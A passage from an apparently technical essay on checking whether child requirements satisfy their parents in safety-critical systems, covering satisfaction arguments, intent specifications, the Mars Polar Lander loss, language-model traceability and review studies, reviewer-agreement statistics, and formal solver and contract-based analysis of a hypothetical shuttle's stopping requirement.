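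All this takes a lot of work. Hull, Jackson and Dick first met the idea in the modernisation of Britain's West Coast railway, where a team from Praxis Critical Systems was already recording "design justifications". That project has about 500 satisfaction arguments, and two to five engineers spent about three years maintaining them, or roughly three to seven working days per argument. Hull, Jackson and Dick consider the effort well worthwhile because it gave greater confidence that the system will meet its requirements. They don't report how many faulty decompositions the arguments exposed, and confidence is a poor substitute for that count because a wrong but well-written argument can also raise it.

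### Intent specifications

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, builds the reasons into the structure of the specification. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist explain in *Reducing the Effects of Requirements Changes through System Design* that each level of an ordinary specification gives the "what" and the level below it gives the "how", but readers cannot work out the "why" from either. They may then guess a design decision's purpose wrongly or ignore it.

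An intent specification has seven levels:

- Level 0: project management, including the safety plan
- Level 1: the system's purpose, with its goals, constraints, hazards and assumptions about the environment
- Level 2: the principles, including physical laws, on which the design rests
- Level 3: the behaviour of each part as seen from outside
- Level 4: the detailed design
- Level 5: the code and hardware
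- Level 6: records from operation

From level 1 down, each level describes the whole system in its own terms and supplies the goals for the level below. Links run in both directions, so an engineer can follow them from a line of logic up to the reason for it. Navarro and colleagues give an example from TCAS, the collision avoidance system on airliners. The logic at one level depends on whether another aircraft is "on the ground". The level above defines that phrase, which they call "surprisingly complex", and gives the engineers' reasons for choosing the definition. With a comparable entry for the Airbus at Warsaw, a reviewer would have known why the spoilers needed 6,300 kg on each main gear, and been prompted to ask what happens when one gear touches down late.

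The method also changes the trace table. Navarro and colleagues use a matrix whose columns are design principles and whose rows include assumptions about the environment as well as functional requirements and design constraints. A star marks each place where a row bears on a column. In the shuttle's matrix, road grip would have its own row, with stars under the braking principle and the choice of 30 km/h. An engineer who learned that the service would run in November could read along that row to see which decisions to reconsider.

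TCAS also shows how much rework a missing assumption can cause. About four years after the original requirements and design were complete, when the system was close to trials on commercial flights, experts found that it did not adequately handle the case where the pilot of the other aircraft ignores its advice. In that case, TCAS must be able to reverse the advice it gives its own pilot. Adding reversals required extensive changes, some of which introduced subtle errors that took years to find and fix.

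Navarro and colleagues tried their approach on the control software of a NASA robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. They wanted to arrange a design so that changing a requirement would affect as little of it as possible. The trial is evidence that engineers can write such a specification for real software, but it was not designed to measure how often the recorded reasons would expose a bad decomposition.

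### The Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost contact with its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, as it descended to the surface of Mars. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, published the official investigation, *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The report lists the system requirements for detecting touchdown beside the software requirements that replaced them, which omit one sentence of the originals.

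The lander came down on rocket engines, which had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 m, while the lander was still on its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. In tests these false signals mostly lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.

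The system requirements were, in shortened form:

1. Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. However, do not use the data until the lander is 12 m above the surface (later changed to 40 m).
2. Before using the data, test each sensor with two successive readings, and ignore any sensor that appears to have failed.
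3. Treat two successive positive readings from one sensor as touchdown.

The software requirements covered the reading rate, the sensor test and the two successive readings. They left out the sentence that begins with "However".

The code therefore started checking for touchdown long before landing. Two positive readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart, set a flag that meant "touchdown", and nothing cleared it. At 40 m the software tested the sensors, as its requirements specified, and they passed because the false signals had stopped by then. The software then found the flag set and shut down the engines, and the lander fell and hit the ground at about 22 m/s. The next lander's software prevented this with one extra line that reset the flag.

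That is the most probable sequence, but it isn't certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. JPL could conclude only that a premature shutdown was likely if the lander was still healthy at that stage. There is good evidence for the mechanism, though. Engineers ran two leg deployment tests on the next lander under realistic temperatures, and in each test, at least one leg produced a false signal long enough to shut down the engines.

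Intent was lost twice here. The obvious loss is the missing sentence, but the system requirement had already omitted the reason for that sentence, which was to guard against failed sensors and false signals. It included a reason for reading the sensors early, but none for waiting to use the data. Even with the full text, the designers could have written code that recorded a touchdown at 1,500 m and acted on it at 40 m, and argued that it did not use the data too soon. A rationale such as "unfolding the legs can produce false signals" would have ruled that out.

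A coverage check might well have missed the omission. All three numbered system requirements have counterparts in the software requirements, so a count by number comes to 100%. *Advanced Traceability* advises engineers to put only one statement in each requirement. If the rule about waiting had been a separate requirement, numbered 4, the check would have shown it as a parent requirement without a child.

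Neither unit tests nor system tests covered the omitted sentence, because unit tests checked only the stated software requirements and the sentence was also missing from the list of requirements for system tests to verify. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had given an indication of the false signals, but the team did not consider them when it reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later. The engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend that review.

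### Recovering links with language models

Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, cite an empirical study in which accurate trace links improved both speed and correctness on selected software maintenance tasks. This is only indirect support for using links as evidence of decomposition, because finding the right place to make a change is a different task from judging whether a set of requirements is sufficient. Tracing by hand is also slow and costly, which is why researchers want to automate it.

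In a typical method, software converts each requirement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each high-level requirement, it selects the few low-level requirements (often four) whose numbers are most similar, and a language model then decides whether each pair is related. Researchers report precision, the share of proposed links that are correct, and recall, the share of correct links that the method finds.

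Huang and colleagues start from such a method by Tobias Hey and colleagues, who tested it with OpenAI's GPT-4o on six public datasets. Huang's group reruns it with open-weight models on their own hardware, because the company whose requirements they study could not send the requirements to an outside service. They then extend it to images, since about two thirds of the correct links in their company test data involve a picture, such as a diagram or a table stored as an image.

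| Method and data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hey and colleagues, GPT-4o, mean of six public datasets | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Rerun with open-weight models, same datasets | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Rerun with open-weight models, company requirements | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Huang and colleagues, text and images, company requirements | 0.34 | 0.29 |

In the last row, the method found 49 of 171 correct links and proposed 96 wrong ones. The rerun also missed most of the company links that join two passages of text, finding 17 of 61. Only one practitioner labelled the correct links for each set of requirements, and all the requirements came from one system, so another company's figures could be quite different.

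Better prompts seem to help. In *TraceLLM*, Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine (2026) refine the prompts' wording and choice of examples, and test eight models from 2024 on four datasets. They report beating earlier methods on a score that combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall, but still expect people to review the links. They also report that an earlier trial by Rodriguez and colleagues had a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.85, but warn that it used a small part of one dataset and tested the prompts on the data used to design them. All these figures come from old or fairly small models, so they probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do.

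A project that uses such a tool on its own requirements will not normally know the tool's recall, because measuring it takes a complete list of the correct links. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) does not report recall for this reason.

### Wrong links, missing links and adequacy

Researchers usually treat a missing link as a worse error than a wrong one. *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability* (2025), for example, includes a score that favours recall on the grounds that a missing link typically does more harm. For a decomposition claim, which error is worse depends on how the team uses the links.

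If the link from V1 to the brake requirement, B1, is missing, anyone who asks whether detection and control are enough to stop a shuttle will notice that the linked requirements don't include brakes. Finding B1 then takes an hour or so. The larger danger is that someone later changes V1, impact analysis doesn't reach B1, and B1 keeps a value that suited the old requirement.

A false link can hide a gap from the coverage check. Suppose the shuttle has a requirement to stop if a door opens while it is moving, and nobody has written any children for it. A tool links it to a requirement that the doors close before departure, because both are about doors and movement. The parent no longer appears on the list of requirements without children, so the check misses the gap. In Huang and colleagues' company test, the 96 wrong links were spread over 63 high-level items, an average of about 1.5 each.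 Coverage calculated from unreviewed links of that quality would mean very little.

Better models should reduce both kinds of error, but the links would still not be evidence of adequacy. Hey and Frattini (2026), in *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery*, tested five methods of linking requirements to code on 189 descriptions of how people use a system. The methods did better where the descriptions contained implementation detail, probably because it brings the wording closer to that of the code. Requirements engineers usually regard such detail as a defect, so a feature that makes links easier to find does not necessarily make a requirement better.

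*ReqToCode* (2026) adds that all recovery methods work retrospectively. A recovered link records only that two finished texts appear to be related, and they would appear just as related if the child requirement were far too weak. A link that an engineer creates while writing the child at least records that the engineer had the parent in mind.

A tool with perfect precision and recall would reproduce the shuttle's trace table exactly, because B1 is a child of V1. Asking the tool for the reasons behind the links would help only where the documents contain those reasons. Given the Mars Polar Lander's two lists of requirements, a good model could probably have found the missing sentence, but it would also have needed the results of the leg test to explain the sentence's purpose.

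## Manual and machine-assisted review

A reviewer reads a parent requirement, its child requirements and the reasons for them, and looks for ways a team could meet every child requirement and still miss the parent's purpose. Hawkins and Kelly object that reviews are "subjective and not repeatable" but give no measurements. Experiments on requirements inspection, and a few figures on agreement between reviewers, give some idea of how serious the problem is.

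### What reviewers receive

To review the shuttle's stopping requirement, V1, a reviewer needs:

- V1 itself, and the hazard behind it
- its three children: P1 for detection, C1 for control and B1 for braking
- the design of the parts responsible for them
- the stopping-distance argument and its domain assumptions
- the derived requirements, such as the filter that ignores detections shorter than 0.2 s
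- a description of the route and the weather in which the shuttle runs

The last item is the one that mentions rain, but it is easy to leave out because the operator probably holds it. Hawkins and colleagues separate requirements validation from design review in SACE, but a reviewer of the requirements still needs to see the design, because nobody can judge whether 15 m is a sensible detection distance without knowing what the brakes can do.

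Reviewers often have to assemble this material themselves. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Drawing on Tim Kelly's 2007 work, the paper explains that reviewers who have to find the argument in so much material may end up checking its presentation instead of its content. Safety case authors also tend to assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do.

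Kelly's own procedure for reviewing an assurance argument has four stages, which suit a decomposition too:

1. Understand the argument. The shuttle stops in time because 4.2 m of reaction and 8.7 m of braking come to less than 15 m.
2. Check its form. Every child has a link to V1, and every assumption has a source.
3. Check that it states enough for a reader to judge it. "Normal road conditions" does not.
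4. Try to defeat it. What happens in rain, at 35 km/h, or when someone steps out 10 m ahead?

### The questions to ask

The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes criteria for judging a single requirement. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) reproduces most of the definitions, several of which refer directly to the higher-level requirement. The table lists eight of the criteria as questions and leaves out a ninth, "conforming", which is about house style.

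| Criterion | Question | Answer for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Does the parent need this child? | It needs B1. It does not need the 0.2 s filter, a derived requirement. |
| Appropriate | Does the detail suit this tier? | A deceleration suits the brake subsystem. A brake-pad material would not. |
| Unambiguous | Could two people read it differently? | "15 m away" could mean from the bumper or from the camera. If the camera sits 1 m behind the bumper, the second reading uses up about half the margin. |
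| Complete | Does it state the conditions it needs? | B1 does not mention the road surface. |
| Correct | Does it represent the parent accurately? | V1 covers anyone in the path. P1 does not help with someone who steps out at 10 m. |
| Singular | Does it require only one thing? | All three children do. The Mars Polar Lander's first touchdown requirement did not. |
| Feasible | Can the part achieve it? | Not on a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s². |
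| Verifiable | Could a test settle it? | Yes, but the result depends on the test track. |

A reviewer could ask all of this about P1, C1 and B1 in turn and never add up the stopping distance, because each question concerns one requirement at a time. The decomposition claim is about the whole set, so it needs further questions:

- If every part does exactly what its requirement specifies, is the parent satisfied, and on what assumptions? This is the check that Hawkins and colleagues want at each tier. The shuttle passes it only on a road with enough grip.
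- Which conditions in the argument does no child enforce? Nothing holds the shuttle to 30 km/h.
- What was the parent for, and does its wording cover all of that? At Warsaw, a reviewer could have asked when the spoilers must deploy as well as when they must not.
- Do these children conflict with the children of another parent? Hard braking could throw standing passengers off their feet.

### Walkthroughs, inspections and independence

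In a walkthrough, the author leads colleagues through the work and they ask questions. This is a good way to find out what the author meant, but the author's explanations can also keep the group from noticing a gap in the documents. If the author remarks that the figure in B1 is "for a dry road, obviously", the group learns of an assumption that the requirement still does not mention.

A formal inspection relies more on what the documents contain than a walkthrough does. In the usual arrangement, which Porter and Votta describe in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, several reviewers independently search all or part of a specification for faults, then collect them at a meeting with the author. Someone other than the author normally runs the meeting, a recorder logs the findings, and the work does not pass until somebody has dealt with each one. A team decomposing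 a requirement can use a walkthrough to bring out the intent and an inspection to check that the written requirements express it.

Hawkins and Kelly list five factors that affect how far to trust an item of evidence: independence, personnel, methodology, the level of audit and review, and tools. A reviewer may be a colleague on the same team, a member of another team or department, or an employee of another organisation. In Kelly's account, the developer reviews its own assurance case before the certification authority decides whether to accept it.

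A reviewer who is more distant from the author is freer to object but usually knows less about the system, and may not know anything the author doesn't. An assessor from another company who reads only the shuttle's requirements has the same information about the road as the team that wrote them. A tyre engineer from the author's own company might be formally less independent but more likely to ask about road conditions in November.

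### Closing a finding

Each finding needs a number, the requirement it concerns, a reason, and the name of the person who must answer it. The author either changes the work or explains in writing why no change is needed. The reviewer who raised the finding, or someone equally independent, then checks the answer.

The reason a reviewer records for a finding can determine whether the author fixes the underlying problem. Suppose the reviewer writes only "B1 does not state the road surface". The author can add "on a dry road" and close the finding. B1 is now complete and the supplier's dry-track test matches it exactly, but the shuttle still hits the pedestrian in the rain. If the reviewer had written "on a wet road the shuttle needs 18.1 m to stop and has 15 m", it would be clear that adding "on a dry road" does not resolve the finding.

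A limit of 25 km/h on wet roads would solve this problem by reducing the stopping distance to 13.1 m. Some part of the shuttle, or its operator, would then have to detect when the road is wet. This new requirement needs review like the others.

### How many faults reviewers find

In the 1990s several groups measured how well people find faults in requirements documents. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) divided 48 graduate students into teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a water-level monitor and one for a car's cruise control. The teams used combinations of three methods. Ad hoc reviewers relied on their own experience, checklist reviewers worked through a list of questions, and scenario reviewers each followed a set procedure for finding one class of fault.

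Teams using scenarios found roughly 35% more faults than teams using checklists or ad hoc review. Scenario reviewers found more of the faults their procedures targeted and no fewer of the rest. Checklist reviewers did no better than ad hoc reviewers, although many organisations rely mainly on checklists to fix uneven reviews. Meetings brought no net gain, because the new faults found there were offset by faults that one member had found alone and never reported. A team can avoid that loss by collecting everyone's written findings before the meeting.

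Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and saw the same pattern. A replication by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) found no advantage for scenarios, although its results on meetings matched the original experiment's. The case for assigning reviewers different procedures is therefore reasonable but not settled.

Perspective-based reading, a related method, has each reviewer read as a particular user of the document, such as a designer, a tester or a customer. In a trial with professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, it did better than their usual technique wherever the difference was statistically significant. The advantage was clearer on generic documents than on NASA's own, perhaps because the developers already had good habits for reading NASA documents. For the shuttle, reviewers might read as a brake engineer, a test driver, the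 operator's route manager and a parent with a pushchair. Of these four, the route manager seems the most likely to consider conditions in November.

Another remedy is to have several teams inspect the same document independently and pool their findings. Johnny Martin and Wei-Tek Tsai proposed this in *N-Fold inspection* (1990). In a follow-up, *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin planted a known number of faults in a document and gave it to nine teams. The figures usually reported are that one team of three finds 35% of the faults and all nine teams together find 78%.

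These figures support half of Hawkins and Kelly's objection, because a second team does not reproduce the first team's findings. But this variation is also why the method works, since the other eight teams would have added nothing if every inspection had produced the same findings.

The teams also tended to miss the same faults. If each team had an independent 35% chance of finding any given fault, nine teams together would miss about 2% of the faults (0.65⁹), but they missed 22%. Some faults are evidently hard for everyone to find, and adding similar teams is a slow way to catch them.

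In all of these experiments, the reviewers looked for faults within one document. They did not judge whether the requirements at one tier were enough to satisfy those at the tier above. Detection rates would probably be lower for a fault like the shuttle's, where the missing fact is in neither tier.

### Estimating how many faults remain

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many faults they have both missed, using a method called capture-recapture that biologists use to count animals. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, one reviewer finds 12 faults in a set of decompositions, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first one's 12, or half. If that reviewer finds half of all faults, then 10 is half the total:

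N = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain.

The calculation is valid only if the reviewers work independently and every fault is equally easy to find. Suppose the set contains 10 more faults that all depend on wet roads, and neither reviewer thinks of rain. The counts are still 12, 10 and 6, so the estimate is still 20, but the true total is 30 and 14 faults remain undetected. Obvious faults also make the estimate too low, because both reviewers find them, which increases the overlap.

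Assigning reviewers different perspectives makes the estimate too high. If they look for different kinds of fault and find only 2 in common, the formula gives 60, even if they have found nearly everything between them. A team that assigns perspectives should therefore not use this formula. With similar reviewers, it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum. An estimate of 4 remaining faults is then a good reason to keep looking, and faults may remain even when the estimate is zero.

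### How far reviewers agree

Detection rates measure what reviewers find, but an assurance case also depends on whether they accept each decomposition. In a second illustrative example, two reviewers judge the same 100 decompositions. Both accept 80 and both reject 5. Only the first accepts another 8, and only the second accepts the remaining 7.

They agree on 85%, which sounds good. But the first accepts 88 in total and the second 87, so they would often agree even if they made their decisions at random at those rates. The expected agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 = 0.7812. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the reviewers achieved:

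κ = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The low value reflects a real problem: at least one reviewer rejected 20 of the decompositions, but both rejected only 5 of those. (Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, so a team should report the four counts along with it.)

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses the ratings that two safety experts gave to defeaters written by a language model. The defeaters concerned two assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. The experts used a scale from 0 to 2 to score each defeater's account of what was wrong, where in the argument the flaw lay, and why it mattered.

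| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The experts agreed on the "why" score for 42 of 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%. Both gave the top score so often that they would have agreed on 57% by chance, so kappa is slightly below zero.

This study involved only two people, and it concerns the quality of objections to an argument, not whether a set of child requirements is sufficient. Still, it supports the criticism of subjectivity fairly well. The experts agreed least about reasons, which are also the core of a satisfaction argument. Recording reasons would not by itself make reviewers agree, but it would give a third person something to examine when they disagree. This point is based on how disputes get settled, and these studies do not measure whether recorded reasons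 help reviewers find more faults.

### Why unstated intent still needs a reviewer

Some of the subjectivity is inherent in the task. V1 covers pedestrians in the shuttle's path, but its author presumably also wanted the shuttle to stop for a person in a wheelchair and not for a poster of a person. A tool can compare P1 with the wording of V1, but someone has to ask the author, the operator or people who use the street whether P1 captures what the author wanted.

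Disagreement between reviewers can be useful. If one reviewer thinks "pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter and another does not, the perception team could easily disagree in the same way. Averaging their scores would hide the disagreement, so the project should settle the question with whoever owns the parent requirement and record the answer.

### Language models as reviewers

Shefa and colleagues ran the closest test of language models on this task. Three evaluators, two of them with decades of experience, independently judged 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station against seven INCOSE criteria, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic judged the same requirements 100 times each, with a description of the problem and of how people would use the arm.

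The main model, Claude Opus 4.7, found a median of 33% of the faults the experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the places where the experts saw none. About half of its flags were wrong. Its accuracy was 74%, the same as a tool that never flagged anything would have scored, because most of the possible faults were absent.

The model's results were worst on the criteria most closely related to decomposition. For "correct", which concerns whether a requirement accurately represents its source, it missed a median of 89% of the faults. For "necessary", it missed 100% in every run. The published rates imply that the experts marked nine requirements as incorrect and only one as unnecessary, so the 100% figure is based on a single requirement. The 89% figure is more reliable, since the model caught at most one of the nine in any run.

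These results apply to a project only with several limits. The models judged requirements one at a time, so the study did not test whether a set of child requirements satisfies its parent. Each model received one plain prompt with no worked examples, and a better prompt might help. Later models may do better than the newest ones tested, which date from April 2026, but progress was uneven. GPT-5, from August 2025, found a median of 47%, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, found 30%. (The abstract credits the 47% to an Anthropic model, but the detailed results give it to GPT-5.) On a second set of 20 requirements, written by students in 20 minutes and full of obvious faults, GPT-5 found 61% and nearly all its flags were right.

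Models that review whole arguments have similar problems. Yu and colleagues tried GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They consider the models useful assistants, and DeepSeek-R1 the best of the four, but some comments were too generic to help and others were invented. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) describes earlier model-based tools for finding defeaters as promising, but limited in coverage and still in need of human judgment.

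Adding a language model to a human review does not necessarily improve it. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students inspect the requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT and one without. The students looked for "smells", such as vague pronouns and contradictory numbers. With ChatGPT, they scored about 8% lower on a measure that combines missed smells and false alarms, and took about as long as without it. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so the "negative effect" in the title overstates the result. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between sessions. The students were novices using models from 2025, and experienced safety engineers might use such a tool quite differently.

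### Repeatable output and correct output

A language model's results can vary between runs on the same text, so using one does not resolve the complaint that reviews are not repeatable. Across the 100 runs by Shefa and colleagues, Opus 4.7 found from 13% to 50% of the faults, so a team that ran it once could not know whether it had a good run or a bad one. Setting the temperature of GPT-5.4 to zero, which should make its output less random, still left a range of 20% to 50%.

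Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the worst reviewers in the study, but its results were highly repeatable. It found 3% of the faults, or about one in 30, in every one of its 100 runs. Ranked on repeatability alone, it would place above every human team in the inspection experiments.

Running a model several times can help a team sort the model's findings, since those that recur may deserve attention first. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a security company's benchmark for faults in code rather than in requirements, ran each model five times on identical tasks. Of the findings that matched the company's own scanner, 85% appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of those that did not match. An unmatched finding could still be a real fault that the scanner missed, and a match shows only that two tools agree.

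Pooling many runs of Opus 4.7 would probably have caught more of the incomplete requirements, because some runs found all of them and others none. It would not have caught the unnecessary requirement, which every run missed, and it would have produced more false alarms. Runs of one model share training and a prompt, so they probably miss the same faults even more often than the nine inspection teams did. For the same reason, a capture-recapture estimate based on two runs would be far too optimistic.

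Asking a model a specific question might work better than asking it to find faults in general. For example, a model given the stopping-distance argument and asked to list every assumption about the road may well mention rain, because plenty has been written about wet roads. A team can check this by planting known faults in its own old decompositions and counting how many its reviewers, human or model, find. Famous accidents make poor test cases because the accident reports are probably in the model's training data.

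## Formal analysis of a decomposition

Formal analysis is the other kind of evidence that Hawkins and Kelly list for a decomposition. An engineer writes the parent requirement, its children and the domain assumptions as formulas, and a program checks whether the parent follows from the rest. Anyone who runs the same program on the same formulas should get the same answer, so the complaint that reviews are not repeatable largely does not apply. The program does not check whether the formulas express what the requirements were intended to mean.

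### Proving the shuttle's stopping requirement

The program can be a solver, which looks for values that make a set of formulas true, or a model checker, which looks through a system's possible behaviour over time. The shuttle's stopping requirement is simple arithmetic, so a solver is enough. The steps are:

1. **Name the quantities.** Let v be the shuttle's speed, x the distance to the pedestrian at the moment of detection, t the reaction time, b the deceleration the brakes can produce, and g the most the road allows. The actual deceleration, a, is the smaller of b and g.
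2. **Write the parent.** V1, which requires the shuttle to stop before it reaches a pedestrian in its path, becomes vt + v²/2a ≤ x.
3. **Write the children.** P1 becomes x ≥ 15, C1 becomes t ≤ 0.5 and B1 becomes b ≥ 4.
4. **Write the domain assumptions.** The speed is above zero and no more than 30 km/h, and the road allows some minimum deceleration. P1 also needs the assumption that the pedestrian is visible and in the path at 15 m, or x ≥ 15 could not be true.
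5. **Check consistency.** Ask the solver for any one set of values that satisfies everything in steps 3 and 4.
6. **Check entailment.** Add the opposite of the parent, vt + v²/2a > x, and ask again. If no values satisfy the whole set, the parent follows from the children and assumptions.
7. **Read the counterexample.** If the solver does find values, they describe a case in which every child and assumption holds and the shuttle still fails to stop in time.

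On a road that allows a deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the solver finds no counterexample. The proof is easy to follow by hand. Stopping distance grows with speed and reaction time and shrinks with deceleration, so the worst permitted case is 30 km/h, 0.5 s and 4 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 12.85 m.

The satisfaction argument for V1 assumed a deceleration of only 3.2 m/s², and the proof fails at that value. The true threshold is 3.205 m/s², which had been rounded down, and at 3.2 the shuttle needs 15.02 m to stop, 2 cm over the 15 m limit. The 2 cm has no practical importance because nobody measures road friction that finely, but a human reviewer would probably have accepted the rounded figure.

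If the team leaves out the road assumption, the solver will return a counterexample. It could be a wet road that allows a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², or a road that allows only 0.1 m/s², which is slipperier than any real ice. An engineer who sees the second might add "the road is not icy", run the check again and get another failure. Each time, someone has to decide whether the case could happen on the route. If it could, the requirements or the design must change; otherwise, the team should record the assumption that rules it out, with a source.

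### A pedestrian at 10 m

If someone steps out from behind a parked van when the shuttle is 10 m away, the shuttle hits them at about 17 km/h, because it needs 12.85 m to stop even on a dry road. The proof remains valid because it covers only pedestrians who are in the path when the shuttle is 15 m away. Further proofs from the same formulas cannot reveal the problem, because they all assume x ≥ 15.

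V1 has no such exception. It covers any pedestrian in the path at any distance, which no vehicle could achieve. The translation into formulas replaced an impossible requirement with a feasible one, and someone responsible for V1 should have made that choice openly. They might have decided that the shuttle should also stop for a person who appears at 10 m, since on a dry road it could stop from 25 km/h in 9.5 m.

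A translation that let x take any positive value would have exposed the gap. The solver would have immediately returned a counterexample to V1, and the engineer would then have had to write down a minimum distance and justify it.

### Contradictory and empty premises

Step 5 matters because a contradictory set of premises entails every conclusion. Suppose the requirement not to throw passengers off their feet has a child, B2, which limits the brakes to 2.5 m/s². No value of b is both at least 4 and at most 2.5. A counterexample to V1 would have to satisfy all the premises and break V1. No values satisfy the premises, so there is no counterexample, and the solver reports V1 as proved. For the same reason, it would also report as proved that the shuttle stops within 1 m, or that it never stops.

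The remedy is to have the solver look, before attempting a proof, for one ordinary case in which all the premises hold. If it cannot find one, the premises conflict. Many solvers can also identify a small group of conflicting formulas, here B1 and B2. Another quick test is to try to prove something absurd, such as stopping within 1 m.

Consistent premises can also prove a requirement vacuously, meaning that it holds only because its trigger never occurs. For example, "Whenever the detector reports a pedestrian, the brakes apply within 0.5 s" is true of a model in which the detector never reports anything. Engineers check for this by searching for a run of the model in which the trigger occurs. They can also remove the premises one at a time and repeat the proof. If the proof still succeeds without C1, the formula for stopping distance probably omits the reaction time.

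These checks can miss flaws. In the Warsaw case, checking that the spoilers deploy in at least one run would expose a design that never deployed them, but the Airbus logic would pass because it worked on ordinary landings. To expose its flaw, the analysis would need a formula for the missing half of the intent, that the spoilers deploy promptly after touchdown, and a model in which one wheel can land nine seconds after the other.

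### Contracts between components

The assumptions so far are all in one list, but in practice different suppliers make the detector, the controller and the brakes, and each component depends on the others. A contract for a component consists of what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Cimatti, Dorigatti and Tonetta, who built the contract-checking tool OCRA, express both in terms of the variables at the component's interface, so a supplier can meet the contract without knowing how the other components work internally.

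| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Whole shuttle | Pedestrian in the path at 15 m; speed up to 30 km/h; weather on the route, including rain | Stops before the pedestrian |
| Detector | Pedestrian visible at 15 m | Reports the pedestrian by 15 m |
| Controller | A report arrives | Applies the brakes within 0.5 s |
| Brakes | A command arrives; the road allows 4 m/s² | Slow the shuttle at 4 m/s² |

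Let A and G be the system's assumption and guarantee, and let Aᵢ and Gᵢ be those of component i. The component contracts refine the system's contract if two conditions hold:

- A and all the component guarantees together entail G.
- For each component, A and the guarantees of the *other* components entail Aᵢ.

The shuttle fails the second condition. Nothing in the system's assumptions, and no other component's guarantee, entails a road that allows 4 m/s², because the route includes rain. A check on the whole list would also have failed, but the contract check points to the brake supplier's assumption as the place to start. (The detector's assumption has a similar problem, since a pedestrian can be in the path at 15 m and still be hard to see.)

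Contracts suit industries in which a manufacturer buys entire subsystems and combines them. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) starts from this practice and provides ways to combine contracts that separate teams write about the function, timing and safety of the same component. Engineers can also use contracts before they settle on a design. In *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Rouquette, Pinto and Incer (2024) use the Pacti tool to relate component specifications to system specifications for a spacecraft rendezvous and an aircraft's thermal management.

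The second condition lets each component rely on the others, which can lead to circular reasoning. Suppose the shuttle estimates its speed from the camera image. The camera gives correct estimates as long as the shuttle travels at 30 km/h or less, and the speed controller keeps the shuttle at or below that speed as long as the estimates are correct. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, so both conditions appear to hold. But if the shuttle travels at 40 km/h with a wrong estimate, both components still satisfy their contracts, because neither component's assumption is true.

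A sound check uses each component's full contract, "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", instead of the guarantee alone. The 40 km/h case satisfies both contracts, so the check finds it as a counterexample.

Circular contracts are valid if the dependence runs forward in time. Suppose the shuttle starts at rest with a correct estimate. Suppose also that the camera's estimate is correct whenever the speed was within the limit a moment earlier, and that the controller keeps the speed within the limit for the next moment whenever the current estimate is correct. Both guarantees then hold at every later moment by induction. The starting condition needs its own evidence, because it would not be met if the computer restarted while the shuttle was rolling downhill at 40 km/h.

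### Refinement patterns in KAOS

KAOS, a requirements method that van Lamsweerde helped to develop, breaks goals down into subgoals until each one is the responsibility of a single component or person. Its standard for a good refinement is close to the one above: the subgoals and domain properties entail the goal and are consistent, and no subgoal is unnecessary.

KAOS provides refinement patterns that have already been proved, so engineers don't have to prove each refinement from scratch. The milestone pattern splits "if C, then eventually T" into "if C, then eventually M" and "if M, then eventually T". For the shuttle, C is a pedestrian in the path, M is brakes applied and T is a stopped shuttle. The case pattern splits a goal by circumstance, such as one subgoal for dry roads and another for wet ones. It also requires the premise that the cases cover all circumstances, which gives the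 team a reason to ask about ice and wet leaves.

Patterns help with writing the component requirements, while contract refinement is better for finding components that rely on something nothing else provides. A pattern's proof covers only what is in the pattern. The milestone pattern guarantees only that the shuttle eventually stops, which could be after it hits someone, so the stopping-distance calculation is still needed.

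### An aircraft wheel brake system

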